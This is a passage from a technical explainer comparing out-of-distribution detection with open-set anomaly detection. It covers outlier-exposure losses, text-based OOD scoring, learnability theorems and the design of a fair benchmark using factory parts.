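In the usual version for classifiers, training adds a loss that is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability on an outlier. For K classes, this loss is

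−(1/K) Σₖ ln p_k.

With three classes, the loss on an outlier is 1.10 if the model gives each class equal probability and 3.08 if it gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Training therefore discourages confident predictions on outliers, so a low maximum probability at test time suggests that the input is out of distribution.

A detector may not need thousands of varied photographs, so having only ten scratched parts may be less of a disadvantage than it seems. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff and colleagues varied the number of outside images used to train an ordinary classifier. On their ImageNet test, where one class was normal and 29 others were anomalous, 64 random images were enough to beat the previous best method, which had an AUROC of 0.857. On CIFAR-10, 128 images made the classifier competitive with the best detectors that used no outliers.

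Ten scratches may be far less informative than the 64 images, which came from a very varied collection. Ruff and colleagues found that more variety generally improved detection. Even slight blurring of the 64 images sharply reduced the AUROC. Ruff and colleagues recommended moving to more challenging tests, such as MVTec AD.

A large supply of outside images may also be of little use to a factory. DRA, for example, detected unseen carpet defects much better after training on altered photographs of the carpet than after training on photographs of other industrial products.

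Rozumnyi and colleagues found something similar with words instead of images. They used models that measure how well an image matches a piece of text. One of their methods, NegLabel, adds the names of things outside the known classes and computes the score

s(x) = K / (K + N),

where K is the image's total similarity to the known names and N its total similarity to the added ones. A low score suggests an OOD image. For a photograph of a Denison barb, K might be 3 and N might be 1, which gives a score of 0.75. If the list also included "Denison barb" and this raised N to 13, the score would fall to 0.19.

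The table shows the share of Fi-ImageNet-1k images missed for each choice of added names, averaged over eight models. As before, the threshold rejects 5% of normal images.

| Added names | Number of names | OOD images missed |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven other methods) | 0 | 77.8% |
| Dictionary words unlike any known class | 5,000 | 74.6% |
| Close relatives of known classes, listed by a language model | About 19,600 | 58.6% |
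| Both lists together | About 24,600 | 58.8% |
| True names of the OOD objects | 522 | 13.8% |

The shortest list worked best by far because it named exactly what appeared in the test, though no real user would have that list. Adding 5,000 unrelated words to the close relatives made almost no difference. The outliers' coverage therefore matters more than their number, in OOD detection as much as in OSAD.

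Some OOD detectors also have to find their own outliers. In *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) pick out likely outliers from unlabelled data collected during use, which contain both normal and OOD inputs. They then train a classifier to separate these outliers from the labelled normal data, and prove limits on the errors in both steps. In OSAD, IMPACT similarly looks for anomalies hidden in its training data.

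### What learnability theory shows

Learnability theory asks whether a detector can approach the lowest possible error if it gets enough training data. Fang and colleagues (2022) defined this question for OOD detection. The detector trains on samples from a normal distribution D_in and must later separate them from samples of a distribution D_out that it has never seen. If a share α of the test inputs comes from D_out, the error is

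(1 − α) × share of normal inputs rejected + α × share of OOD inputs accepted.

Normal training data alone cannot show which detector to use, however much there is, because the best detector depends on where the anomalies lie. Suppose that in two factories, normal values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of the test inputs are anomalies. In the first factory, the anomalies lie between 2 and 3, so a detector that accepts only values from 0 to 1 makes no errors. In the second, they lie between 0.5 and 0.6, so the same detector misses them all and has an error of 0.5, while one that also rejects this narrow range has an error of only 0.05.

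A detector can't always learn to tell normal data from anomalies, even if the two never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved this for a restricted class of detectors, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved it without that restriction. However many normal examples a detector has, the gaps between them could contain either more normal data or anomalies.

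Garov and Chaudhuri then looked for extra conditions that make detection possible. They distinguish a weaker kind of success, where the detector works given enough data but the amount it needs depends on the normal distribution, from a stronger kind, where one sample size is enough for every distribution that meets the conditions. All the rows below assume that normal data and anomalies don't overlap.

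| Extra condition | Weaker kind | Stronger kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A minimum distance between normal data and anomalies | Yes | Yes, if normal data have limited extent |
| A smooth density for normal data or for anomalies | Yes | Yes, if normal data have limited extent |
| A convex region of normal data, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| A convex region, and normal data that have a density | Yes | No |

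The minimum distance is the easiest to explain. Suppose healthy blood pressures range from 100 to 140 and anomalies are always more than 5 away from every healthy value. A detector can then accept everything within 5 of a healthy example without ever accepting an anomaly. Examples at 104, 112, 120, 128 and 136 are enough to cover the whole healthy range.

This takes far more data when there are many measurements. If healthy values fill a range of 40 on each of ten measurements, covering them all takes at least 4¹⁰ examples, or about a million. The condition itself may also fail in a factory, because some dents are very shallow.

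Smoothness limits how abruptly a density can change. It doesn't require a gap, but it does mean that anomalies can't be concentrated in a tiny space between normal examples. Suppose the density of anomalies on one feature changes by at most 0.04 per unit. A gap of width 1 with normal data on both sides can then contain at most 1% of the anomalies, so a detector that wrongly accepts the whole gap misses no more than that.

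These theorems assume that the detector is trained without anomalies. The positive results also apply to OSAD, because a detector can ignore its labelled anomalies. For example, if dents meet one of the conditions that make detection possible, they can still be detected when the training data also includes ten labelled scratches.

The impossibility results for out-of-distribution detection also apply to this task when the seen anomalies provide no information about good parts or unseen anomalies. Suppose scratches look the same in every factory, whatever its good parts and dents look like. A detector without labels could then generate such scratches itself, so ten labelled examples can't make an impossible problem solvable.

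The impossibility results for out-of-distribution detection don't necessarily carry over when the labelled anomalies are a random sample of all the anomalies that will occur, because the problem is then ordinary two-class classification. By a standard theorem, this is learnable if the possible boundaries are simple enough, as measured by their VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the boundaries can split in every possible way. Garov and Chaudhuri give a problem with a VC dimension of only 1 that is impossible to learn from normal data alone, but a classifier could learn it from enough random examples of both classes.

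But ten labels may be too few for this. A type that makes up a tenth of all anomalies has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of not appearing in ten random examples.

The theory therefore doesn't show which task is harder. OSAD can't be harder in principle than OOD detection from the same normal data without class labels, because it has the same information plus a few labelled anomalies. But most OOD detectors also have class labels, which Garov and Chaudhuri leave out of their analysis. If OOD detection has product labels and OSAD has examples of scratches, neither task has all the information that the other has.

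### A fair test

A fair experiment would use the same images, normal data and unseen anomalies for every detector, and change only the labels and outliers available in training. For example, a factory might have photographs of good nuts, screws and cables, and every detector would have to flag dented parts and stray bottle caps without training on either. The detectors would then all have the same aim, whereas an ordinary OOD detector might otherwise be expected to accept a dented nut as a nut.

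| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Good parts with and without product labels | The effect of class labels |
| Good parts with and without ten scratched parts | The help or harm from labelled anomalies |
| Ten scratched parts or ten parts with varied faults | The effect of variety among the labels |
| Ten outside photographs or 10,000 | The effect of the number of outliers |
| Ten scratched parts without product labels, or 10,000 outside photographs with them | The two tasks as researchers often set them up |

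Only the last comparison puts one typical task against the other. The first four are needed to explain its result.

All the detectors should use the same pretrained network, image size and amount of training. The researchers would have to choose settings and decide when to stop training without using any images of dents or bottle caps. Pretraining also needs care, because ImageNet includes a bottle cap class. A network pretrained on it may already have features useful for detecting bottle caps, even though the factory's training data contain none.

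The researchers should report results for dents and bottle caps separately, giving both the AUROC and the share caught at a fixed false-positive rate. They should also draw the labelled anomalies from each type of fault in turn, because the choice of labelled fault can change which detector does better. For detectors that use product labels, they could report classification accuracy separately.

The design should also control how unusual the anomalies are, as Yao and colleagues did. They measured how far each class of anomaly lies from the centre of the normal data, then compared three arrangements: obvious anomalies in training and subtle unseen ones, the reverse, and subtle anomalies in both. The arrangement affected the results considerably. As the share of unseen anomalies grew, GANomaly, which learns to reconstruct normal data, did better in the second arrangement, but DevNet did not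 improve in the first.

In a fair test, which task is harder might depend on what the factory needs to catch. The ten scratched parts could help more with detecting dents, while the product labels could help more with detecting bottle caps.
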